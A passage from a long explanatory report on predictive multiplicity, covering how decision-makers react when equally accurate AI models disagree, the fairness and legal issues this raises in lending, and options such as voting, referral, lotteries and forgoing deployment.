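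The results for separate groups are even less precise. For applicants from underrepresented minorities, the estimated effect was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

### Small and large gaps between the scores

Of the applicants whose scores differed, 45% had scores only one step apart. Few officers would treat a 6 very differently from a 7, so including these cases could hide an effect among applicants whose scores were further apart.

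Lee and colleagues checked this and found no consistent pattern. However, the effects they list for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher appear to have their signs reversed. At a gap of three steps, for example, they report that 5.3% of these applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when officers saw the lower one, yet they list the effect as −3.7 points. Recalculating the effects from the reported admission rates, and combining both groups of applicants, gives this:

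| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 (2.1) |

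The corrected figures still don't rise steadily with the gap. At a gap of five steps, officers admitted 1 of 230 applicants when they saw the higher score and 11 of 232 when they saw the lower one. Officers saw only one score and couldn't know how large the gap was, so this reversal is hard to explain except by chance.

But the corrected figures cast doubt on the claim that officers were unmoved even when the models disagreed substantially. Across all gaps of two steps or more, seeing the higher score raised admission by about 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.4), a relative increase of about a third over the 3.1% admitted when officers saw the lower score. Because this grouping was chosen after the results were known, the increase is a reason to reanalyse the data and not a firm finding.

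Lee and colleagues also separately checked applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model. They report an average effect of −0.5 points, but their admission rates imply about +0.5, with an interval from roughly −1.4 to 2.4. About 9% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so this check can't rule out a sizeable effect either.

### What the admissions officers didn't know

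The officers saw one score and had no information about the other. The experiment therefore tests whether an arbitrary difference between models affects the final decision. It does not test whether telling officers about the difference would help them.

The study also doesn't show why the effect was small. Officers may have mostly ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, but they note that applicants with higher scores were much more likely to be admitted and take this to mean that the scores mattered. However, the models learned to predict admission from much of the same material that officers read, so the scores would correlate with the decisions even if no officer looked at them. A comparison group of applicants whose officers saw no score would have settled the question.

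The result may not carry over to lending. Admissions officers are experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and have wide discretion. A bank with a fixed threshold approves or rejects loans by score unless an officer steps in. Even officials with discretion sometimes follow scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges made exceptions for young defendants.

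### Advice from one, three or five models

Officers can act on disagreement between models only if they see it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with real competing models. For each of three tasks, they trained many decision trees and kept as advisers the 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Each adviser was therefore 70% accurate, but they made different mistakes.

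The 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each did one of three tasks. They predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. In each of 50 cases, a participant made a prediction, saw the advisers' predictions with short explanations, and then made a final choice. Participants' initial predictions were correct about 64% of the time.

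The main comparison, with 260 of the participants, varied the number of advisers:

- **Income:** average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, a statistically significant gain.
- **Dating:** median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three, which was also significant.
- **Reoffending:** the number of advisers made no significant difference.

Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The remaining 88 participants saw three advisers with human names, faces and a chatty style, which made no significant difference to accuracy.

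Participants with three advisers could have improved just by following the majority, which is often more accurate than any one model, so their gain doesn't show that they understood the disagreement. If the trees had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The true figures were probably lower because trees trained on the same data share many errors. Even so, a bank might get much of the same benefit by averaging its models and showing the officer one result.

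### Agreement makes people follow wrong advice

People relied heavily on unanimous advice. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of three advisers.

| Task | Switched to the majority's correct answer: unanimous / split | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
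| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

On the income task, people who had the right answer gave it up about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to accept good advice. The two effects largely offset each other. When a participant's first answer differed from that of most advisers, final accuracy on the income task was 57% with unanimous advisers and 51% with split ones. The difference was not significant on the other tasks.

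Following models that agree can still be sensible, because their agreement is often evidence that they are right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement influences people even when it is not evidence of accuracy. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The model gave one verdict on each car from photographs alone, one from the technical details alone, and one from both together. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed with each other.

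When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%. It also cut the share who overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People overruled wrong advice 46.2% of the time when they didn't see the verdicts and 46.7% when they did.

The display therefore made participants more likely to follow the system's advice without helping them notice its mistakes. Following the advice more often helped in this experiment because the model judged prices better than the participants did. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display, while always accepting the advice would have produced an accuracy of about 75%.

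The study is less informative about competing models. All three verdicts came from one language model, and participants may have thought that one of them, a combined verdict, settled any conflict between the other two. Only eight of the cars with matching verdicts had wrong advice, so the drop from 37.5% to 25.0% is based on few examples. Participants never learned whether they had been right. Disagreement did not predict errors here, so ignoring it was reasonable, and people might use it better if it did. Still, the study is the clearest evidence that a message such as "all models agree" can mislead.

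### Disagreement makes people doubt good advice too

Earlier experiments found a different response to conflict. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that got 15 of them right. Some also saw a second opinion, a real answer from another online worker.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made participants less likely to follow the model both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, described some of the opinions as coming from another AI model. The label made no detectable difference, but in two of the four versions with a second opinion, participants were less accurate than when they had only the model.

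The second opinions in these experiments were often much less accurate than a competing model would be. The model was right on 15 of 20 reviews (75%), and one group of workers agreed with it on only about 30%, or 6 of 20. Even if the model was right on all 6 of those and the workers corrected all 5 of its mistakes, they would have been right on at most 11 reviews (55%). A participant who gave the workers' opinions as much weight as the model's predictions would reject a lot of good advice.

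Agreement also had a weaker effect here than in the newer studies. Lu and colleagues found no sign that people relied on the model more when the second opinion matched it. This may be because a second opinion that is often wrong makes people suspicious in general.

A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for a second opinion only when they wanted one. Having the option still led to fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections. Among people who asked, and whose second opinions usually matched the model, wrong acceptances fell without a rise in wrong rejections. This is promising for a button that shows a loan officer the other models' scores. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

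Tsuchiya and Baba found that participants' accuracy improved on all three tasks when four of five advisers agreed, but on none when the advisers split three to two. The three-to-two split also significantly lowered participants' confidence on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. A simpler explanation is that a nearly even split provides little information about the right answer. A warning should make people less confident in such cases.

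### How often good advisers disagree

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much disagreement to expect from an ideal panel. Condorcet's 1785 theorem assumes that advisers judge a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right more often than not. As the number of advisers grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. The paper adds that visible disagreement among them also becomes almost certain.

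They count a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side. With K advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)

The two subtracted terms cover panels with at most one dissenter, so the formula gives the probability of two or more. If ten independent models are each 80% accurate, a loan officer who saw all ten results would find at least two dissenters 62% of the time, although the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

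When advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to look split than to have a correct majority. This happens with 14 or more advisers at 70% accuracy and with six or more at 60%. (A panel can be both split and right, so these chances can add up to more than 100%.) At 80% accuracy or above, a panel of any size is more likely to have a correct majority than to look split. Nothing yet suggests that people respond differently on either side of this threshold.

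For a particular case, the size of the majority is more useful. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the majority leads by d votes, the chance that it is right is

p^d / (p^d + q^d)

Suppose 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, split 8 to 6. With a lead of two votes, the majority is right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%. Before the vote, the chance of a correct majority was 93.8%, so an officer is right to trust the majority less after seeing this split. The formula also supports the simpler explanation for the three-to-two splits. With a lead of one vote, even an ideal panel of five is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

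Competing models are far from independent, because they share many of their errors. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, advisers with related errors split less often than independent ones, and a unanimous panel can be wrong much more often than a formula that assumes independence implies. A bank therefore can't calculate the reliability of an 8–2 split from the number of models. It has to look at past borrowers with similar splits and count how often the majority was right.

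### Showing a probability

A display could also show one model's uncertainty without showing other models. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested this with 445 people. Each judged credit risk from German loan records, or predicted either incomes or students' results. Participants saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty.

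The researchers made the estimate by creating 100 slightly altered copies of each case, running them through the model and checking how much its probabilities varied. This measures how sensitive one model is to small changes in the data, not how much competing models disagree.

Seeing the model's prediction alone improved participants' accuracy a lot. Adding the uncertainty estimate improved it a little more, though barely significantly (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the estimate. But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty did better than the model itself, as did only 2 of the 150 who saw just its prediction.

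In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty as either a single value or a range, shown on either a dial or a plot of dots. Neither choice made a significant difference. If this also holds for disagreement between models, designers needn't spend much time choosing between a dial and a plot of dots.

The information was probably more useful in the study than it would be at a bank. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, while a loan officer may wait months or years for a default. Marusich and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates against the true outcomes of the cases before showing anyone the estimates. A bank can do this for past borrowers but not for new applicants, who may differ from past ones.

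### What a loan officer's screen should show

None of these experiments tested the effect of showing real decision-makers a conflict ratio (the share of models that disagree with the majority), but their results support some forms of disclosure over others.

The screen should show the separate results only when they differ, as Mishra and colleagues suggest, because showing agreement made people miss more of the system's errors. But an officer who knows that the software flags conflicts will soon learn to read a missing flag as agreement, so the screen should also show how often the model has been wrong in cases without a flag.

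The warning should also explain what the conflict means. A message such as "6 of 10 models would approve" leaves the officer to guess whether this is alarming or normal. With invented figures, a better message would be:

"Equally accurate models give different results for this applicant. In past cases like this one, the recommendation was wrong 38 times in 100, compared with the usual 20 in 100."

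The officer can judge how much less to trust the recommendation when the models disagree by comparing the error rate in those cases with the rate when they agree. If the two rates are the same, disagreement doesn't predict mistakes in the bank's data, and a warning about it won't help the officer make a more accurate decision. The decision could still be arbitrary when the models disagree, which may matter to the applicant.

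Detailed arguments from each model seem less useful. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which adding an explanation of each model's reasoning to a simple disagreement signal could make people rely too much on the system. The individual scores could appear only when someone clicks a button, which fits the more hopeful result from the experiment on optional second opinions. The scores should be easy to find because they show how far apart the models are.

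These experiments all gave people information about individual cases, so their results may not apply to a notice on a model card. Studies of model card readers have mostly measured understanding and opinions, so we don't know whether an ambiguity figure for a whole dataset would change anyone's decision.

### The experiment that is missing

The most useful next study would add disclosure to the admissions design. It would use applicants about whom two equally accurate models disagree, and randomly vary which model's score the officer sees and whether the officer is also warned about the disagreement. If the warning works, the decisions of warned officers should depend less on which score they saw. This test doesn't require knowing the right decision, which is a major advantage in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

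Suppose officers approve 60% of these applicants when they see the higher score and 40% when they see the lower one, and the researchers want to detect whether a warning halves this 20-point gap. With n applicants in each of the four groups, the standard error of the change in the gap is roughly 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change, the study needs

n ≈ (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784

or about 3,100 applicants in all. If the models disagree about one applicant in five, the bank would have to process nearly 16,000 applications, fewer than the admissions study covered. The true number would be somewhat larger because each officer decides many cases, and much larger if officers were as hard to sway as those in the admissions study seem to have been.

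A third group of officers should see a calibrated probability of repayment and no mention of other models. Without this group, researchers might not be able to tell whether the warning itself helps officers or whether any reminder that the model can be wrong would help as much. The study should also include applicants on whom the models agree, to test whether officers start deciding these cases with too little thought.

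Reducing the influence of an arbitrary score may not improve decisions, since officers could rely on their own prejudices instead. The researchers could test accuracy separately by giving the same officers old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. Those applications would come only from people who got a loan, so the test would show whether the warning helps officers spot likely defaults, but not whether it helps them approve good applicants whom the bank would have refused.

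## What developers and deployers can do when models disagree

A warning about conflicting scores leaves the loan officer to resolve the conflict for each applicant. The bank or its supplier can also decide in advance how to handle these conflicts. They can choose a model for some reason besides accuracy, combine several models, refer cases where the models disagree to a person, give applicants the benefit of the doubt, hold a lottery, or decide not to use a model.

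The ten loan applicants from the first example show how much the results can differ. Models A and B disagree about four of them, two of whom would repay. As before, the bank earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a default.

| Policy | Loans | Defaults | Good customers refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use model A alone, or model B alone | 6 | 1 | 1 | $800 |
| Approve if either model approves | 8 | 2 | 0 | $400 |
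| Approve only if both models approve | 4 | 0 | 2 | $1,200 |
| Toss a coin for each contested applicant | 6 on average | 1 on average | 1 on average | $800 on average |
| Refer the four to an officer who judges them all correctly | 6 | 0 | 0 | $1,800, less the cost of the officer's time |

The bank couldn't know these results in advance, and most officers make mistakes. Without an officer, the bank earns most by refusing everyone the models disagree about, while good customers do best if the bank accepts anyone whom at least one model approves.

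### Choosing by a second criterion

A developer with several equally accurate models can keep the one that is best in some other respect, such as simplicity or equal treatment of groups. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls the full list of requirements a "meta-rule". In its example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and approve about the same share of good customers in each group. The developer writes down the rule, the reasons for it, and any limits on money, time or data that cut the search short. The bank can then tell an applicant why it used this model rather than another equally accurate one.

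Only someone with the training data and code can search this way, but it may take little extra work because developers already train many models. They could keep every model that meets the rule and describe the rule on the model card.

A second criterion rarely leaves just one model. The fairness tie-break that Marx and colleagues applied to compas_arrest still left 102 models. A developer could keep adding criteria until one model remained, but using a criterion invented only to break a tie is almost as arbitrary as choosing by random seed.

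Ganesh and colleagues warn that, deliberately or by overfitting, developers can end the search with a model that does well on a fairness measure but is no fairer in practice. Developers should therefore check the chosen model on new data.

### Less discriminatory models in US law

American lawyers have a particular interest in fairness as the second criterion, because of a doctrine called disparate impact. It covers credit, housing and employment, and a company can break it without intending to discriminate. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), describe three steps:

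1. Someone shows that a company's system gives opportunities to different groups at different rates. For example, a bank approves more men than women.
2. The company argues that the system is a business necessity, often because no other model is as accurate.
3. The company can still lose if the other side finds an alternative that serves the business equally well with a smaller disparity.

Predictive multiplicity makes the third step easier to win, since equally accurate models often approve different people. It also weakens the second step, because a company can't easily argue that it had to accept the disparity to keep its model accurate. Some legal scholars conclude that companies should have to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one. Dai and colleagues report that some businesses, mostly financial institutions, already do this.

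The legal pressure has weakened, however. A 2025 executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, like other agencies, had stopped enforcing such claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Black and colleagues point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and that lenders took the doctrine from official commentary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organisations representing them.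 Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such case.

Dai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the executive order had not changed the written law and that companies could still be liable, which is a fair reason for a lender to keep searching. But they wrote before the events of 2026, and a lender should no longer rely on older accounts of Regulation B.

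### How much unfairness the choice can remove

Dai and colleagues also asked how much a company could gain by looking for a fairer model. They used three standard datasets covering German credit records, American incomes and health insurance claims. For each, they looked for the predictions that best equalised the share of favourable results between two groups, such as men and women, while staying within an error tolerance.

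They could eliminate the gap by giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the credit and health data, and slightly more than two points on the income data.

Closing a gap can cost so little because some predictions are nearly coin tosses. If a person has a probability p of a favourable outcome, reversing the most accurate prediction costs, on average,

|2p − 1| correct predictions

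Suppose the most accurate model predicts that 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women will repay. The bank could close this gap by predicting repayment for 50 more women, each with about a 45% chance of repaying. Each change lowers the expected number of correct predictions by about 0.1, so all 50 lower it by about 5, or half a percentage point of accuracy across 1,000 applicants.

These results are an upper limit on what a bank could achieve. The method counts any list of yes-or-no predictions as a model, so it could reverse the result for one woman and leave it unchanged for an almost identical one. It also uses each person's group to decide whose prediction to change. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids considering sex in lending decisions, and Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far a search may use such information.

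A more realistic method is to train models without regard to group, then compare their fairness. In a random sample of about 40 models from the German credit data, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest would reduce the gap between groups by 46%. On the health data, sampling randomly from all possible lists of predictions barely reduced the gap, but sampling ordinary linear models worked better. A developer can't tell in advance how much a search will reduce the gap, but one with a small credit model can find out with little computation.

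Making a model fairer also changes who is affected by the choice of model. When the gap on the German data disappeared, the fairest model's predictions differed from the most accurate model's for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues see this as a new inequality in who gets arbitrary predictions. But their method closes the gap only by giving more favourable predictions to the less favoured group and fewer to the other, so the women whose predictions changed would have benefited.

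### Combining models

A developer who doesn't want to choose one model can take a majority vote among several. If 60% of all competing models would approve a loan applicant, one model picked at random approves the applicant 60% of the time. A vote among 11 random models does so about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98% of the time. Voting therefore removes most of the randomness from the decision, except when the models are almost evenly split on an applicant. Black and colleagues recommend voting for central authorities such as governments, which have a special duty to be consistent.

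*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* goes further and edits the models until they agree. Its main method, pairwise reconciliation, works like this:

1. Find two models whose scores differ most on held-out data.
2. Pick out the people for whom one model's score is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Use the true outcomes to see which model did worse on these people.
4. Shift that model's scores for them towards the outcomes and the average of all the models.
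5. Keep the change if it reduces the error, then repeat with other pairs.

In the earlier example, 65% of renters with steady jobs repay. One calibrated model gives them a score of 0.80 and the other gives them 0.50. Reconciliation would move both scores to the correct value, 0.65.

The researchers tested the method with 25 models on each of four datasets. They measured how often two models gave the same person scores more than five percentage points apart.

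| Dataset | Fall in disagreement | Change in accuracy, compared with averaging the models |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult) | 99.7% | +0.3% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 99.8% | −0.7% |
| Moving home | 90.5% | +1.0% |
| Travel time | 96.1% | +2.6% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement between the models with little or no loss of accuracy. Voting and averaging leave the measured disagreement unchanged because they don't alter the models themselves. Voting can still be useful, because an applicant gets only the combined result.

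The experiment measured agreement among 25 models that the researchers had edited to agree. A more informative test would reconcile each of two separate sets of models, then check whether both sets give each person the same result. If they don't, an applicant's result still depends on which set the developer started with.

### What a combined model can hide

A combined model gives one answer, so an applicant approved by 51 of 101 models gets the same result as one approved by all 101. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes reconciled predictions as "more difficult to challenge" than those of a single model and presents this as an advantage, but a rejected applicant could reasonably see it as a disadvantage.

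The seriousness of the objection depends on why the models disagreed. With the renters, each model had overlooked something, and combining them corrected the mistake, so the applicant lost nothing of value. When models disagree because the data have too little information, a vote makes the answer stable without making it more certain.

Models that agree may also still share errors. The same study compared each prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in the held-out data. Reconciliation alone improved the match between predictions and outcomes by 1% to 5%, far less than it reduced disagreement. A second method, which adjusts each model to fit the outcomes of similar people, improved the match by 6% to 14% but made predictions slightly less accurate on all four datasets.

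The simplest answer to the objection is to record the conflict ratio before combining the models and report it with the result. This takes almost no extra work for a developer that has already trained the models.

### Abstaining and referring the case

When models disagree, a system can withhold its answer and refer the case to a person instead of giving the majority's answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested a strict version of this approach on medical images. A set of two, five or ten models gave a diagnosis only if all of them agreed. The paper then measured how often a second set of the same size gave the same diagnosis.

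With ten models per set, this figure was higher than for pairs of single models in 18 of the 20 combinations of image type and network design. It rose from 93.3% to 95.9% for one design on abdominal CT scans, but fell for two designs on breast ultrasounds, in one case from 89.4% to 87.0%.

In almost all of the remaining 13% of cases, the second set must have abstained, so the fall doesn't mean that the sets contradicted each other more often. Even if competing models are evenly split on an ultrasound, the chance that two random sets of ten are unanimous for opposite answers is only about 1 in 500,000.

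Abstention therefore replaces arbitrary diagnoses with arbitrary referrals. If 5% of competing models would give a patient a different diagnosis, a random set of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them and referring the patient. An unnecessary referral is usually much better than a wrong diagnosis, but it creates extra work for someone. Larger sets abstained more often and were right more often when they did answer, although on chest X-rays they still made the errors that all the models shared.

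A bank can limit its officers' work by referring only applicants with a high conflict ratio. If it referred every applicant on whom any competing model disagreed, and ambiguity were 44%, as on compas_arrest, officers would have to handle nearly half of all cases.

Referring a case to a loan officer is worthwhile only if the officer does better than the models. An officer who can phone an employer or ask about a missed payment may well do better, but one who has only the application form probably won't. That officer may also just follow the main model's recommendation if it is on the screen, so it seems sensible to hide it until the officer has made a first judgement.

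### The benefit of the doubt

A bank could also settle disagreements between its models in the applicant's favour. Consistently favouring one outcome is easiest to justify when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a clinic might order a second scan if any of its ten models detects signs of a tumour, since a needless scan does less harm than a missed cancer.

The case is weaker for loans. In the table of ten applicants, approving everyone whom either model approves helps both good customers but halves the bank's profit. The bank also lends to two people who will default, which can leave them worse off too.

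The rule "approve if any model approves" needs a limit. If the class of models is flexible enough, a thorough search can find an accurate model that approves almost any given applicant, so the rule could approve nearly everyone. A bank could instead require approval from, say, 30 of 100 models trained in the ordinary way. A deployer would also have to decide which result is favourable, which is obvious for a loan but less so for surgery.

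When places are limited, deployers cannot give every doubtful case the benefit of the doubt. A clinic with 100 places that admits one doubtful case has to turn someone else away.

### When there are too few places

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that limited places create many more possibilities than competing models reveal. In the ten-applicant example, each model approves six people, five of whom repay. The number of ways to choose six people with this result is

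(5 of the 6 who repay) × (1 of the 4 who default) = 6 × 4 = 24

Models A and B find only two of these 24 equally profitable selections.

Jain and colleagues measured the problem with data based on the patients of a large hospital. They simulated a care programme for people likely to have several chronic illnesses, which admitted the highest-scoring patients from 1,000 candidates at a time. They collected competing models in four ways and found that having many models didn't guarantee varied selections. About 1,000 models made by altering a neural network's weights produced only 54 different selections, whereas about 1,000 models trained on resampled data each produced a different one.

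In one version, there were 250 places and about 320 qualified patients. Each model selected about 219 qualified patients, so 32% of those who qualified missed out. Depending on the method used to find the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place from any of them. At the top of that range, the models excluded nearly all the same qualified patients.

Averaging the models didn't solve this. The combined model chose older patients more often than a random equally good selection would. Choosing the fairest of the models' selections helped only partly. The Black patients whom the hospital's models selected were sicker than the selected White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. Even in the fairest selection from any of the models, they had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the White patients, although an equally good selection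 with a ratio of about 0.9 existed.

However, the hospital couldn't have found that selection at the time. Jain and colleagues call two selections equally good if they include the same number of patients who turn out to qualify, which the hospital learns only later. A random draw from all such selections would include each qualified patient about 68% of the time and each unqualified patient about 5% of the time, so the hospital would need to know who qualified before it could make the draw. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and conclude that decision-makers should collect better information. The study is good evidence that competing models repeatedly exclude the same people, but it exaggerates how much better a real hospital could do with the data it has.

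### Randomising on purpose

One of Jain and colleagues' proposals is a partial lottery, which a hospital can run with the information it already has. With 100 places, the hospital would give 75 to the patients with the highest scores and award the other 25 by lottery among the next 50, with better odds for higher scores. In four simulated versions of the programme, the lottery reduced the share of chosen patients who qualified by between almost nothing and two percentage points. In one version, models trained on different features produced a slightly fairer selection than the lottery, with an illness ratio of 1.10 compared with 1.14, although Jain and colleagues write that the lottery beat every set of competing models on fairness.

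The moral argument for a lottery is that people with equal claims should have equal chances. If two patients need a place equally and the model can't reliably distinguish them, always choosing the one who scores 0.71 over the one who scores 0.70 lets a trivial difference decide who gets it. A lottery also gives some chance of a place to people whom every model ranks just below the cutoff.

Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which nobody thought about. A developer who happens to keep the model from seed 42 has chosen arbitrarily, while one who draws the same model at random from those that meet a written rule has chosen randomly. The applicant's odds are the same either way, but the developer who draws at random has had to consider the alternatives and can explain the decision.

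Drawing a model at random for each case is harder to defend for important decisions. A rejected applicant could reapply until a favourable model came up, and two identical applicants could get opposite answers on the same day. Black and colleagues suggest this approach for minor, repeated choices, such as which advertisement to show.

It is also less accurate than averaging the models, by 1% to 4% on the four datasets in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Most of this loss comes from not averaging the models rather than from the randomness. A developer who picked one of the same models at random and used it for everyone would have the same accuracy on average.

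### The same refusal everywhere

The strongest reason to want variety is that one model may serve many organisations. Suppose 80% of competing models would refuse an applicant. If ten lenders all use the same randomly chosen model, the applicant has an 80% chance of refusal by all ten. If each lender draws its own model independently, the chance is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Researchers call the first situation outcome homogenisation. It can arise even if no lender intends it, because lenders often buy from the same vendor or rely on the same credit scores. Majority voting can make it worse, since lenders that each combine many good models may all arrive at the same predictions. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that private lenders and employers might each pick one model at random instead.

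Creel and Hellman, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argue that arbitrary decisions are a moral problem mainly when they shut the same person out everywhere. On this view, a bank's arbitrary refusal is tolerable if another bank might approve the applicant. Black and colleagues reply that US credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions whether or not the applicant has alternatives. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different credit bureaus. These differences protect some people from being refused everywhere, but they also make the result depend on which bureau a lender happens to use.

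Both concerns are reasonable, and how much each matters depends on the setting. Ganesh and colleagues observe that job seekers usually apply to several companies, while a defendant or patient often faces a single decision with no equivalent alternative. Variety between employers can therefore give a rejected applicant another chance, which variety between judges does not give a defendant.

Using different models wouldn't help everyone. In the hospital simulations by Jain and colleagues, some qualified patients got no place under any of the competing models. Helping those patients would require better data or a lottery.

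### Not using the model

Marx and colleagues suggest that when predictions conflict, a developer might ignore those predictions for the people concerned or even "forgo deployment". They don't say how much ambiguity would make this necessary, and no single level would suit every use, since a film recommender, for example, is harmless even with 50% ambiguity.

The argument against deployment is strong if the organisation would have to refer so many cases that the model saves little work. It is also strong if predictions are often wrong even when the models agree, because neither voting nor referral would catch those errors. The two compas_arrest models compared earlier come close to this second situation, as they were wrong 31% of the time when they agreed.

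Rejecting a model doesn't remove arbitrariness if the officers who would decide instead also disagree with one another. The organisation should give several officers the same past cases and compare their consistency and error rates with the model's.

When better fitting cannot remove the conflicts between models, a developer can also change the data, the type of model or the requirements it must meet. Marx and colleagues conclude that these were the only options in their experiments, because the baseline was already the most accurate linear classifier on the training data. For example, a lender whose models disagree about applicants with no credit history might ask for rent records, which could be more useful than any way of counting the models' votes.

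### What a buyer can do

Most of these options need several models, so they are open mainly to whoever has the training data and code.

| Option | Developer with the data and code | Deployer that bought one model |
|---|---|---|
| Second criterion | Train many models and keep those that meet a written rule | Ask what alternatives the supplier compared |
| Combining | Vote, average or reconcile | Only with a second model |
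| Referral | Refer cases on which the models disagree | Refer cases with scores near the threshold |
| Benefit of the doubt | Approve if a set share of models approve | Lower the threshold for everyone |
| Randomising | Draw a model at random or hold a lottery | Hold a lottery near the cutoff, if the model gives scores |
| Not using the model | Withhold it or collect better data | Decline to buy |

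Referral and the benefit of the doubt are cruder when deployers use them. A deployer that referred only scores near the threshold would miss people like the earlier applicant, whose score of 0.80 was unstable. The lottery is the main exception, because it requires only one model's scores.

Some deployers can do more than the table shows. A bank with thousands of past loans can train a simple model of its own and refer applicants for manual review when the two models disagree. An employer that makes 20 hires a year has too few outcomes to train such a model.

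Otherwise, the buyer has to bargain before signing for ambiguity figures at several tolerances, the rule the supplier used to choose its model, and access to a per-person tool. A national bank or a government department may get these, but a small credit union probably can't. If every supplier refuses, the credit union's only remaining protection is not to buy. A supplier with many customers could also give different competing models to different lenders, so that an applicant rejected by one wouldn't necessarily be rejected by the others, but no individual lender has much reason to ask for this.

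## What people affected by a decision want and can do

When models disagree about an applicant, the bank or its supplier decides how to handle the conflict, and the applicant has to accept the result. Computer scientists and philosophers have done most of the debating about whether this is fair. For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed ordinary Americans. The respondents cared a lot about how developers settle disagreements between models, but gave little sign that the disagreement itself bothered them.

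### Eight tasks and a second AI

The researchers wanted tasks that differed in how much was at stake, how uncertain the right answer was, and whether the AI gave a reward or a punishment. Since people may disagree about the first two, 199 adults in a preliminary study each rated and ranked four tasks from a list of 18. The researchers dropped three tasks that people found unclear or unrealistic, including college admissions, and chose eight of the rest.

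| Stakes and uncertainty | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, high uncertainty | Place on a preventive care plan | Job probation |
| High stakes, low uncertainty | Tumour detection, leading to more tests | Tax audit |
| Low stakes, high uncertainty | Airline seat upgrade | Rebooking from an overfull flight |
| Low stakes, low uncertainty | Early access to a shopping app | Removal of fake reviews |

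Loan approval was on the list of 18 but not among the final eight.

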